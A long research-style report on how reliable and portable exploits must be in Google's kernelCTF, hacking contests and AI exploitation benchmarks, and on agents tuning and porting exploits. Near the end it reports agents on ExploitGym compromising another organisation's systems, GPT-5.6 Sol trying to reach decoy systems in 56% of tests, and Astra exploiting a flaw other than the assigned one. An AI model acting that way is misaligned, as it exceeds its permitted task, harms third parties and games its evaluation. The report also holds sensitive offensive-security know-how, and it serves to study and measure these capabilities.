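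A long-term-support (LTS) kernel is a version that Linux developers keep fixing for years. User namespaces and io_uring are features that expose more of the kernel to ordinary programs. Administrators can switch them off, so Google learns more from an exploit that works without them.

The payments suggest that reliability was a fairly low priority. Avoiding user namespaces earned twice as much as being reliable. An unreliable exploit that used a zero-day and no user namespaces could still earn $61,337 on the LTS kernel, only 14% less than a reliable one. Raising a success rate from 90% to 99% earned no further payment.

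Google was stricter about a second target, a hardened kernel with experimental defences, where an exploit had to work at least 70% of the time to earn anything. One of the defences spreads kernel data randomly across separate parts of the heap, so an exploit that does nothing to get around it can still succeed by luck. If it succeeds in one attempt out of ten, it has a 90% chance of capturing a flag within 22 attempts. Without the threshold, Google might have paid for such an exploit and wrongly concluded that somebody had defeated the defence. The threshold therefore served more to test the defence than to ensure that exploits were dependable.

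### Published success rates

Nebula Security says its exploit for GhostLock, a flaw that had been in Linux for 15 years, was 97% reliable in its own tests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google paid the company $92,337, which is exactly the sum of the base reward, all three bonuses and the higher COS payment in the older rules. The exploit therefore probably passed Google's 90% reliability test.

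A team at Seoul National University received the same amount for exploiting another flaw, Bad Epoll, which suggests that their exploit passed too. *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) warns that Bad Epoll could affect the latest Android devices. But the award is evidence that the exploit works on Google's server builds, and an Android version would also have to work from inside an app's sandbox.

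Entrants' reported success rates warrant some caution. A reader of Calif's blog tried an exploit whose submission notes gave a 100% success rate, and reported that it usually triggered a kernel error instead. The reader's machine may have differed from Google's, so the complaint is weak evidence about the exploit's true rate. Anand gives no percentage, because the public record shows only one successful capture.

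These figures can't be averaged into a typical success rate for kernelCTF exploits, because developers have more reason to advertise a high rate than a low one, and exploits that never captured a flag aren't recorded. Google's automatic runs would be a better basis for comparison because every entry goes through the same test. Researchers already reuse the submissions for other purposes, including AI benchmarks such as *ExploitGym* (2026).

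### Changes in 2026

Google seems to have narrowed kernelCTF since it wrote the older rules. Zero Day Engineering's glossary, which is undated but covers flaws from 2026, lists the latest LTS kernel as the only paid target, so Google no longer pays for exploits against COS or the hardened kernel. If this is right, Google has removed both the reward for supporting a second kind of kernel and the only compulsory reliability threshold. Google still offers a separate reward for new exploitation techniques, which entrants can claim without being the first to exploit a kernel version. The current target disables user namespaces, so the bonus for avoiding them may also have changed.

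The glossary is a third party's account, and some payments from 2026 still match the older rules. Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) describes a $10,500 award, the lower COS rate, for a flaw discovered in March. The two awards of $92,337 seem to include the higher COS rate. But Google pays at least a month after a flaw becomes public, so all three awards may be for exploits submitted before the rules changed.

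AI has made the competition harder. Nebusec's team used a language-model system that found more than 300 Linux kernel bugs and contributed to several kernelCTF wins. AI might also be one reason the programme is narrower, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Google has changed its other bounties more openly in response to AI. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that Google cut its standard Chrome rewards because AI tools make it easy to produce detailed reports of little value. Google now favours short reports that it can reproduce. In October, its open-source bounty programme stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities. *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) blames AI for that change. Neither change affects how reliable a kernelCTF exploit has to be.

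### Contests with a time limit

Hacking contests are closer to the usual idea of a bounty, in which an exploit has to work once within a time limit. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) is an intern's account of preparing for one, TyphoonPwn 2026. The target was a laptop running CentOS 9, a Linux distribution. Each entrant had three attempts within 30 minutes and could debug and repair the exploit between attempts. The organisers tested entries in a random order and stopped after three had succeeded. The intern was drawn eighth out of 11, and the contest ended before the exploit could be tested.

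The exploit depended on a race that at first took over 15 minutes to win, so the time limit would have allowed only one attempt. The intern therefore reduced the time to about five seconds. In a final test on a similar laptop, the exploit succeeded in all ten runs. Six took 11 seconds or less and the slowest took 111 seconds, probably because the laptop was overheating.

The intern gained some of this reliability by making the exploit less portable. An earlier version used a technique that needed adjusting for each machine. The intern replaced that technique with a simpler one that suited the way the CentOS kernel was compiled but doesn't work on later kernels. The finished exploit also contained addresses for one build. These choices were sensible for a contest with a single known target.

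Allowing three attempts also makes an exploit look more reliable than it is. If attempts are independent, an exploit that works only 54% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in three. Being able to fix bugs between attempts improves the odds further.

Pwn2Own, the best-known contest of this kind, also allows three attempts, typically of up to ten minutes each. Hyunwoo Kim, who reported Dirty Frag, won its Red Hat Linux category in 2025 and lists a payment of $15,000 for the win. Kim's kernelCTF awards were $51,337 for an LTS exploit, and $71,337 and $81,337 for entries that covered both an LTS and a COS kernel. Bonuses unrelated to the second kernel may account for some of that difference.

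v8CTF, Google's programme for the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, has combined a time limit with a success rate. Its rules have required exploits to work at least 80% of the time and take less than five minutes on average.

### Rewards for complete chains

Apple and Google offer their largest rewards for attacks that resemble those of spyware vendors. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, for exploit chains that can do much the same as mercenary spyware. Bonuses, such as one for bypassing Lockdown Mode, can raise the total above $5 million. Apple also introduced flags that researchers can capture to prove how much control their exploit gains.

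Attacking an iPhone remotely is much harder than kernelCTF, where the entrant's program is already running on the target. A remote chain has to get its own code running on the phone and then defeat each of the phone's other defences. But Apple's guidelines have asked for a "reasonably reliable" exploit without giving a percentage, much as Zerodium did. Apple is also most interested in its latest devices and software. Coruna was useful because it worked on many older iOS versions, but Apple has little reason to pay for that because it has already fixed most of the flaws involved.

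Google's top Android reward rose to as much as $1.5 million in 2026, according to ThaiCERT. A full chain against Chrome can earn up to $250,000, SecurityWeek reports. Rewards this large show that the companies consider such attacks difficult and dangerous, but not that anyone tests the winning exploits on many phones.

### How far the usual claim holds

People often describe bounties as requiring only reliability on a single target within a fixed time. The table compares that description with the programmes' terms, using the older rules for kernelCTF. The crash column is partly inference because contest rules mostly cover whether an attempt succeeds.

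| Programme | Success required | Retries | Time limit | Likely cost of a crash | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kernelCTF, LTS kernel | One flag, or 90% of runs for the bonus | No stated limit | None stated | One failed run | One, with a separate payment for COS |
| kernelCTF, hardened kernel | 70% of runs | No stated limit | None stated | One failed run | One |
| v8CTF | 80% of runs | Unknown | Under five minutes on average | One failed run | One |
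| TyphoonPwn 2026 | One success | Three attempts | 30 minutes in total | One lost attempt | One |
| Pwn2Own | One success | Three attempts | Typically ten minutes per attempt | One lost attempt | One |
| Apple's top award | "Reasonably reliable" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Latest software |

The claim is accurate for TyphoonPwn and Pwn2Own but less so for kernelCTF, which has paid for repeatable success and for a second kind of kernel. Apple asks for a complete chain, which takes much more work than a kernel exploit alone, but it doesn't publish a demanding reliability standard.

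None of these programmes requires one exploit to run unchanged on many builds, and none checks what traces an exploit leaves. None specifically penalises crashes either, though kernelCTF's bonus for 90% reliability limits them indirectly. An exploit can keep retrying after clean failures within a single run, so most failed runs may be ones in which the kernel panicked. An exploit that earns the bonus could still panic the kernel in up to one run in ten.

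### Why Google doesn't ask for more

Google uses kernelCTF to learn how people attack Linux and which defences stop them. At launch, Google (2023) offered up to $133,337 per submission and described the programme as part of a pipeline to "analyze, experiment, measure, and build security mitigations". Code that cleaned up logs or supported 50 phone models would take longer to write and review, and would teach Google little about the flaw.

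Some reliability helps Google tell whether a new defence works. If an exploit worked half the time before the defence was added, it would fail twice in a row 25% of the time even if the defence did nothing. For an exploit that worked 90% of the time, the figure is 1%. Going from 90% to 99% helps much less, because Google can run the exploit again.

Google also wants exploits to be easy to read. Entrants have to explain each step, including how they turned one primitive into another and why they used particular delays. In its draft *kernelCTF exploit submission style guide*, Google asks for short functions, descriptive names, English comments, and named build-dependent values grouped at the top of the file. Coruna's developers also wrote readable code, so this is one part of productisation that Google does ask for, though for a different purpose.

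Nebula released working code for GhostLock, so anyone can now use it on an unpatched machine. Google recommends delaying publication by 30 days, which gives the industry time to install fixes, but fixes can take many months to reach Android phones.

### kernelXDK

Google has also tried to make exploits easier to move between kernels. Its open-source library for exploit developers, kernelXDK, has a database of the addresses and data layouts in each supported build, so an exploit can look up the values it needs instead of containing its own copy. The 2016 iPhone chain had a built-in table for a similar purpose, but many exploits can share kernelXDK's database. Some kernelCTF entrants already use the library, according to Zero Day Engineering.

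kernelXDK is partly meant to let a single exploit run on many Linux distributions, which both bounty hunters and spyware vendors need. But it mainly removes the repetitive part of the work. The STAR Labs intern's method would fail on later kernels even if every address were updated, because it relied on how the older kernel used one of the processor's registers. So a developer using kernelXDK still has to test the exploit on each build before claiming to support that build.

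## What do AI exploitation benchmarks count as success?

An AI agent usually passes an exploitation benchmark if it succeeds once, on one build, no matter how many earlier attempts failed. This is a sensible way to test whether agents can write exploits at all. But it is a lower standard than kernelCTF's bonus, which requires an exploit to work in 90% of runs, and it doesn't show whether the exploit would work on a target's phone.

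The benchmarks differ mainly in how much the agent must achieve. The easiest requires only a kernel crash, while the harder ones require a complete exploit, and a few rerun the exploit before counting it as a success.

### Crashes and primitives

*Patch-to-PoC* counted any kernel crash as a success. The agent received the fix for each of 100 kernelCTF flaws and had up to ten hours to write a program that triggered the flaw. The test kernel included a memory-error detector, which reports corruption as soon as it happens, so the program didn't have to do anything useful with the corrupted memory. The agent triggered just over half of the flaws in a single run, at an average cost of about $4 per attempt. A crash is a failure for someone attacking a phone, so the score measures an early step in exploit development, not how well a finished exploit would work.

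*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* introduces KEX-bench, which requires the agent to produce an exploit primitive. Its 45 tasks, 25 for Linux and 20 for Windows, use 40 known flaws. On Linux, the agent may have to find where KASLR has placed the kernel, make the kernel jump to a chosen address, or read or overwrite a marked block of the heap. On Windows, it has to write a chosen value to a chosen address. The targets change, so the agent can't pass by repeating an old answer.

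The agent can make up to 200 tool calls on a Linux task and 300 on a Windows task, and submit several programs within that limit. One success is enough, even if later submissions fail. A program that works in one run out of ten can therefore earn the same credit as one that always works.

Some successes involve a crash. When the task is to make the kernel jump to a chosen address, the verifier checks for a kernel error at exactly that address. This is good evidence of control, because an exploit is very unlikely to hit a random address by accident. In the heap tasks, the verifier can still check the marked blocks after a kernel error. A program that passes might therefore crash the machine every time, and an attacker would still have to turn it into an exploit that keeps the system running.

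Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, got the best results. Working from a description of each flaw and its fix, it solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks and one of the 20 Windows tasks. With a program that already triggered the flaw, it solved 23 Linux tasks and eight Windows tasks. The strongest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4, so these scores probably understate what newer models can do.

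The study also reports "repeated-run reliability", which measures how consistently the agent solves tasks, not how reliably its exploits work. GPT-5.4 went through the whole set five more times, starting each task with a program that triggered the flaw. It solved between 8 and 13 Linux tasks per run, averaging 10.2, and solved 21 different tasks at least once. On average, it solved each of those 21 tasks in 2.4 of the five runs. The Windows results were steadier, with seven tasks solved at least once, each in an average of 3.4 runs.

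These repeats show how much luck can affect a single run's score. The researchers also did 324 repeated test runs for the Linux tasks, but only to check that the verifiers accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones.

### A captured flag

*ExploitGym* goes further and requires a complete exploit. Its May 2026 version has 898 tasks, of which 193 target the Linux kernel. The others target ordinary programs and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The kernel flaws come from kernelCTF and from syzbot, Google's automated system for finding kernel bugs.

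For each kernel task, the agent receives the source code, the compiled kernel, a description of the flaw and a program that triggers it. It has two hours to write an exploit that escapes from a restricted process on a separate virtual machine and reads a flag. An AI judge then checks whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks (11%), Claude Mythos Preview solved 12 (6%), and no other model solved more than one.

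The researchers obtained these results with important defences off. KASLR was disabled, and the exploits could use user namespaces, which expose more of the kernel. When the researchers reran the solved tasks with the defences on, GPT-5.5 succeeded on eight and Mythos Preview on three.

That drop matters for reliability because, without KASLR, the kernel is at the same address every time it starts, so an agent can find the address on its own copy and write it into the exploit. On a normal machine, the same exploit would nearly always use the wrong address and could cause a panic. Some of GPT-5.5's 22 exploits might therefore work every time in the main test but almost never outside it. The eight successes with defences on are better evidence of a usable exploit, though they also lack a success rate.

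The agent can also reset the target to a clean state and try again so, as in kernelCTF, an exploit that usually fails can still capture a flag.

In ordinary programs with address randomisation on, some agents guessed part of an address until they got it right. This is reasonable against a program that restarts after each wrong guess, but a wrong guess against a phone's kernel could cause a panic.

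The AI judge decides which flaw the exploit used, so it doesn't solve this problem. Its decisions lower the totals considerably. Across all 898 tasks, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but earned only 157 successes, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but earned 120. The other captures relied on a flaw the agent wasn't supposed to use. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the number of captured flags may be the better measure of the threat. Neither number measures how often the exploits would work again.

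The scores can also understate what the models can do. Each model had one attempt per task, and in a longer test Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits after two hours. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so a perfect score may be out of reach. The lack of phone targets is a more serious limitation for judging spyware. ExploitGym has no tasks for Android, iOS or Windows.

### Three rounds out of three

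*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) has the strictest rule for repeated success of the benchmarks, but it uses 41 known flaws in V8 and doesn't test kernels. A V8 exploit would usually be only the first stage of an exploit chain.

Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The agent can see the fix for each flaw, and V8 has its normal defences switched on. Each time the agent submits a program, the grader runs it in three rounds with different memory layouts and different secret values. The agent gets credit for a capability only if the program demonstrates it in all three rounds.

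This rule excludes programs that use a fixed memory address, a common shortcut. In the main test, the agents submitted 429 such programs, with addresses they had either guessed or copied from an earlier run. None received credit, because the important addresses changed between rounds. A benchmark that required only one success with address randomisation off might have accepted some of them.

Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test to run its own code. None of the eight publicly available models did this, although GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw when it used OpenAI's Codex software. Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the agent received occasional prompts, such as to keep going or to submit what it had. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 flaws across the two versions combined.

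An agent can request as many gradings as fit into its 300 turns, and it keeps any credit it earns even if the next grading fails. An unreliable exploit can therefore pass after repeated attempts. Lee and Brumley expect exploits that pass to be reliable in the grader's test environment, but this would follow only if each exploit had a single chance.

If the rounds are independent, an exploit that works half the time has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of passing all three rounds of one grading. If the agent submits it ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is 74% (1 − 0.875¹⁰).

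| Success rate in one round | Passes one grading | Passes at least one of 10 | Passes at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 24% | 75% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 72.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 97.0% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The rule still excludes very unreliable exploits. One that works 10% of the time would need almost 700 gradings for an even chance of passing, which is more than the turn limit allows. But unless we know how many gradings a pass took, it doesn't show whether the exploit works half the time or 99% of the time. The run ends once the agent's own code passes a grading, so the benchmark collects no further evidence about that exploit.

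This calculation shows only what the rule permits. In practice, an agent whose program fails will normally change it before trying again, and the final version may be much better than the first. Lee and Brumley have released the transcripts of the public models, so anyone can count how many times those models were graded. That count wouldn't settle what agents do in practice, though, because these models produced hardly any complete exploits.

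The three separate attempts at each flaw also measure the agent's consistency. Mythos Preview's headline score counts a flaw if any of the three attempts succeeded. For the 18 flaws the model exploited, the median was two successes out of three.

Lee and Brumley exclude reliability and weaponisation from their evaluation, though a spyware vendor needs both. By reliability, they mean whether an exploit still works when the build is uncertain or memory isn't arranged as it was in testing. Weaponisation includes avoiding detection and staying on the device. They warn against treating their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

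Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic recognise the same gap. They point out that stability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell, because an attacker may get only one attempt. They praise one of Mythos Preview's exploits for being nearly deterministic, but the benchmark scores it the same as an exploit that passed by luck.

### Another run on a fresh machine

Anthropic's study *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used a different check. It tested models on 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft disclosed in January and February 2026. The agent received the compiled files from before and after each patch, but no Windows source code. It developed its exploit on a virtual machine running the exact vulnerable build of Windows Server 2025.

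The models had three attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws and used eight of them to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the system. The exploit stage cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 for each of the eight. No other model produced a complete exploit, although Claude Opus 4.8 came close.

Before counting a success, the researchers recompiled the agent's code and ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh machine. This is a stronger test than capturing a flag after many resets, because it excludes exploits that depend on anything the agent changed or left behind on its development machine. An AI grader also ran the exploit and read its code to look for cheating.

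But the fresh machine ran the same build, and the study gives no success rate for any of the eight exploits. An exploit that works half the time has a 25% chance of passing two runs. If all three attempts at a flaw produced such an exploit, there would be a 58% chance that at least one passed both runs. The results therefore show that the eight exploits can work on a second machine, but not that they work nearly every time.

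The same study also tested how consistently three models could write a program that crashes Firefox's JavaScript engine. This could easily be mistaken for a test of exploit reliability because each model made 50 separate attempts at each of 18 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 attempts for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for one flaw each.

In this test, the model wrote a new program each time, and the program only had to crash the browser engine. The result shows that Mythos Preview is very consistent at this early step for some flaws, but we can't infer from it whether the model's Windows exploits are dependable. If the same finished kernel exploit worked in 50 runs out of 50, we could be 95% confident that it was at least 94% reliable.

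Xiao and colleagues say that an exploit is only part of a real attack. The attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and the study tested none of these.

### Newer scores from the AI companies

AI companies use many of the same benchmarks to assess new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. A few months earlier, no public model had completed an exploit in the benchmark's main test.

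OpenAI made five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and gave full credit if any of them ran the agent's own code. Astra could therefore score 100% even if it sometimes failed to write an exploit or its exploits didn't work every time. If it succeeded in 70% of its attempts at each flaw, it would still have about a 90% chance of a perfect score.

OpenAI also suspects that Astra benefited from having old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from its training. Lee and Brumley's grader does not use an AI judge, which they argue makes the results more consistent. The Astra case shows a disadvantage of this design, because ExploitGym's judge would probably have rejected the exploit for using the wrong flaw.

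To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a version with flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) puts the number of flaws at 20. Astra scored 39.0% on them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Each flaw is 5% of the total, so neither score can be a simple count of flaws exploited. The scores are probably averages over repeated attempts, in which case they partly reflect agent consistency. Astra's 39.0% is also a better guide than the perfect score to how it performs on flaws it hasn't seen.

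Scores on ExploitGym have risen too. In May, Mythos Preview had the best result, at 17% (157 successes out of 898). Astra has since reached 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. noze lists 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5.

The scores aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used a revised version of the benchmark, with 869 tasks, 186 of them for the Linux kernel. It also limited the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model could produce but set no time limit. The published percentages combine kernel tasks with V8 and ordinary programs, so they don't show how many kernel exploits Astra wrote.

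The revised version keeps the agent offline, partly to prevent cheating. A flag is good evidence of a working exploit only if the agent has no easier way to get it. OpenAI says that in an earlier incident, agents running ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems. It later tested models on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoy systems they could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

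Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also includes ExploitBench and ExploitGym among its five cyber evaluations. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, improves substantially on Opus 5 in both benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. These can show whether an agent is capable of a multi-step attack, but they don't isolate the reliability of a kernel exploit.

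OpenAI also commissioned tests from Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. One of them, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware, including mobile phones. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

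FrontierCyber is closer to a spyware vendor's work than the academic benchmarks are, because the agent may have to find an unknown flaw in a real product. But the published scores count challenges solved, not how often each solution works, and the two figures can differ widely. In another of Irregular's tests, Astra solved nine of the ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

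When OpenAI assesses how Astra might help attackers, it considers whether the model makes it easier to "develop reliable exploits". However, OpenAI's definition of its Critical level, which Astra reached, requires only "functional" exploits. None of the benchmark scores described here measures how often one finished exploit succeeds over many runs, so they are weak evidence about reliability.

### Portability and stealth

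All five studies test each exploit on a single version of the software, which the agent knows in advance. ExploitGym's kernel tasks cover many flaws and kernel versions, but an agent could solve them all by writing 193 exploits that each work on only one build. A tool like Coruna, which recognises a phone and chooses a suitable exploit, would earn no extra credit.

KEX-bench covers both Linux and Windows but doesn't test portability, because its tasks for the two systems use different flaws. ExploitBench provides several builds of each vulnerable V8 version for debugging and grading. These builds don't represent the range of browsers an attacker would meet.

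OpenAI had Astra adapt one browser exploit from a test build to the official release. This is useful evidence that the model can do some porting, but it is a single case and doesn't count toward any of the benchmark scores.

Stealth counts even less toward success in the benchmarks. The kernel targets are virtual machines that the researchers can reset or replace, so a panic only delays the agent briefly. An exploit can fill the kernel log with errors and still pass. The verifiers check for a crash, a changed value, a flag or higher privileges, but not for traces an investigator could find afterwards.

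Irregular's set of short challenges comes closest to scoring stealth. OpenAI reports that Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in evasion. This suggests that evasion was harder for Astra than exploitation, at least in these tests. But OpenAI doesn't describe the evasion challenges, so the 52% can't be treated as a measure of a kernel exploit's stealth. Getting past security software on a company network, for example, is a different task from leaving few traces on a phone.

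The table compares the five studies' rules. Every task uses one build, and none of the studies measures stealth.

| Study | Targets | What counts as success | Retries | Evidence of exploit reliability | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Patch-to-PoC* | 100 Linux kernel flaws | A kernel crash | Allowed for up to ten hours | None | 56% in one run, 64% over repeated runs |
| KEX-bench | 25 Linux and 20 Windows kernel tasks | One primitive, achieved once | Allowed within 200 or 300 tool calls | None | 14 Linux tasks and one Windows task, or 23 and eight with a triggering program |
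| *ExploitGym*, May 2026 | 193 Linux kernel tasks and 705 others | One captured flag, using the assigned flaw | Allowed for two hours, with resets | None | 22 kernel tasks, with eight still solved when defences were on |
| ExploitBench | 41 V8 flaws | Attacker's code runs in all three rounds of one grading | Any number of gradings within 300 turns | Three successful rounds, possibly after failed gradings | 18 flaws for Mythos Preview in three attempts each; a 100% score for GPT-6 Astra in five |
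| Xiao and colleagues, Windows test | 21 Windows kernel flaws | Full control of a fresh machine | Three attempts per flaw, with testing during each | Successful runs on a fresh machine, but no success rate | Eight flaws |

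## Can AI systems make an exploit dependable and portable?

AI agents have made exploits more dependable and adapted them to new hardware, but only a few cases are well documented. In 2026, agents tuned a Chrome exploit until it worked nearly every time, and an agent adapted a server exploit to a different type of processor in an hour and a half. Neither exploit attacked a kernel, and the agents could test on the target as often as they liked.

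### Tuning a Chrome exploit

The best example of AI improving reliability is in *Journey to Root, Episode I*, by the security research company Calif. It describes a chain of five flaws that begins in Chrome's JavaScript engine and takes over the browser's more privileged graphics process. Three people built the chain part-time with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It worked by the beginning of May 2026, but less often than they wanted. After a couple more weeks of occasional tuning, it worked about 100% of the time.

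Claude and Codex did this tuning with very little guidance. The researchers told them how reliable the exploit had to be, then tested the result themselves. Much of the work was arranging the browser's memory so that the right data ended up in the right place, a step that also commonly causes kernel exploits to fail. The researchers say they could have done it by hand but preferred to spend their time on other tasks.

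Calif doesn't say how many test runs the 100% figure is based on, and names only one build of Windows and one version of V8 that it tested on. The figure therefore shows that agents can make an exploit dependable on a known target, but not that the exploit would stay dependable elsewhere. The whole project took about three months, and Calif estimates that a top security firm would once have needed six months to a year. That estimate is an informed guess, since nobody repeated the project without AI.

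Claude did less well when the target changed. The researchers asked it to move part of the chain from V8's standalone test program to Chrome, where one step no longer worked. Claude tried many strategies without success, then solved the problem immediately after a researcher gave it a four-word hint.

### Two cases from ExploitBench

Mythos Preview wrote a nearly deterministic exploit for ExploitBench, targeting CVE-2023-6702, a flaw in V8. According to Cheng and colleagues, the publicly known exploits for that flaw depended on chance.

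The main judge was Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote the benchmark and has reported more than 20 browser flaws. He and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for this flaw had once discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. Lee says Mythos Preview carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly", although no public description of the technique existed. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, he read the model's transcripts one by one and compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher.

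Lee's opinion is good evidence that the model found a more dependable approach than the public exploits used, but it isn't a measured success rate. The benchmark required only three successful rounds on one build of V8, and nobody has published a longer series of runs comparing the new exploit with the old ones. An exploit that is nearly deterministic in V8's test program can also be less reliable in a browser with many tabs open.

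The other case concerns portability. David Brumley, the benchmark's other author, wrote in a post for Bugcrowd that Mythos Preview created the first exploit for CVE-2024-7965 on x86-64, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. He added that the people who first reported the flaw had not managed this. If exploits already existed for other processors, as his wording suggests, the model extended the flaw's use to a new class of machines.

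However, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study using the same benchmark, lists CVE-2024-7965 among the 20 flaws for which Mythos Preview never ran its own code in the three counted attempts, with or without prompts to continue. There are at least two possible explanations. Lee and Brumley ran five attempts per flaw for Anthropic's models and left two out of the main results, so the exploit may come from one of those two. Or Brumley may be counting an exploit that gained strong control over memory but didn't complete the final step. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether the model produced a complete exploit for x86-64.

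Brumley also has a commercial interest in the subject, because Bugcrowd sells training environments to AI companies. But his overall verdict is fairly restrained. He considers Mythos Preview comparable to a well-trained exploitation specialist but not yet as good as the best human experts.

### Mythos Preview's Linux exploits

The main source on what Claude Mythos Preview did with the Linux kernel is Anthropic's announcement of the model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The team gave the model a list of 100 known memory-corruption flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, using other flaws if necessary. More than half of these attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first prompt.

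The announcement describes two of the exploits in detail. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues are confident that both work because running them gives full administrative control of the machine. They don't say how many times they ran either one or how often it crashed. The "more than half" success rate is the share of flaws for which the agent produced an exploit, so it doesn't measure how reliably each exploit works.

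The announcement also reports a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, in which Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview is far better at writing exploits, but nobody reported how often each of the 181 would work if run again.

On portability, Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that compiling the kernel with different settings would probably break the two Linux exploits "for boring reasons". These problems may well be easy to fix, since Shehada and Qian's agent often ported its Android exploits cheaply, but Carlini and colleagues don't report asking Mythos Preview to fix them. Both exploits also need a network-administration permission that is off by default and unavailable on most hardened machines, where they would fail every time, however reliable they were in the test.

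The announcement also mentions nearly a dozen Linux exploits that combine two to four flaws, most of which were still unpatched or only recently patched in April 2026. Some of these exploits don't need special permissions. The reliability of the nearly a dozen exploits is also unknown.

### From one processor to another

Calif has also published an unusually complete record of an agent moving an exploit to different hardware. Ryan A. and Duong (2026), in *Feeding Claude Phrack Articles for Fun and Profit*, began with an exploit for rsync, a program that copies files between computers. Claude had written the exploit for an x86-64 machine, guided by about a dozen prompts from one of their colleagues. They wanted it to work on a machine with an ARM64 processor, the type that phones use.

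The exploit's hardcoded memory locations were wrong for the new machine, and the colleague had forgotten to share a supporting file. Claude received the exploit, notes from the earlier work and a one-sentence request. In about 90 minutes it rebuilt the missing file, found and fixed five problems, and got the exploit working. The machine had no debugger, so Claude built its own tools to diagnose the failures.

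The first working version of the exploit took about five minutes to run. Ryan A. and Duong asked Claude to make it faster, and Claude cut the time to 14 seconds. Speed can matter in a real attack because the target may disconnect or restart before a slow exploit finishes.

This is productisation work, and an expert could easily have spent a day on it. But the exploit attacks an ordinary program that handles each connection in a separate process. A failed attempt ends only that process and the server keeps running, so the agent could make thousands of wrong guesses, which usually isn't possible with a kernel exploit. The post includes a log of one timed run but doesn't give a success rate.

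### Moving exploits between versions

A single case can't show how often agents succeed at this. *CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests the task on a larger scale, although its targets are Python web applications. The team started with working exploits for known flaws and looked for older versions of the same software that vulnerability databases didn't list as affected. Two researchers tried to adapt each exploit to up to five of these versions, with an hour for each attempt.

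They confirmed that 149 of the unlisted versions were vulnerable. The original exploit ran unchanged on only 22 of them (15%), and the other 127 became the benchmark's tasks. In each task, an agent receives the original exploit, the fix, and the older version's source code, and can test its work in a copy of the target. Two people then check that a successful exploit uses the intended flaw.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a program called OpenHands, completed 74 of the 127 tasks (58.3%). Nguyen-Huu and colleagues also adapted VulScope, an earlier automated method, which completed 11 (8.7%). VulScope was designed for programs written in C and C++, and it ports an exploit by adjusting its input while following the original path through the code. The comparison favours the agents, because VulScope was used on tasks it wasn't designed for and couldn't edit the exploit's code or repair its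 environment. But many ports need those changes, so the agents' ability to make them is a real advantage.

The result depended heavily on what had changed between versions. The table shows the best agent's results. Tasks that involved several changes appear in more than one row.

| What the agent had to change | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Names or entry points in the code | 58 | 79% |
| Configuration | 17 | 71% |
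| Supporting software | 22 | 55% |
| The exploit's input | 41 | 44% |
| The route by which it reaches the flaw | 29 | 31% |

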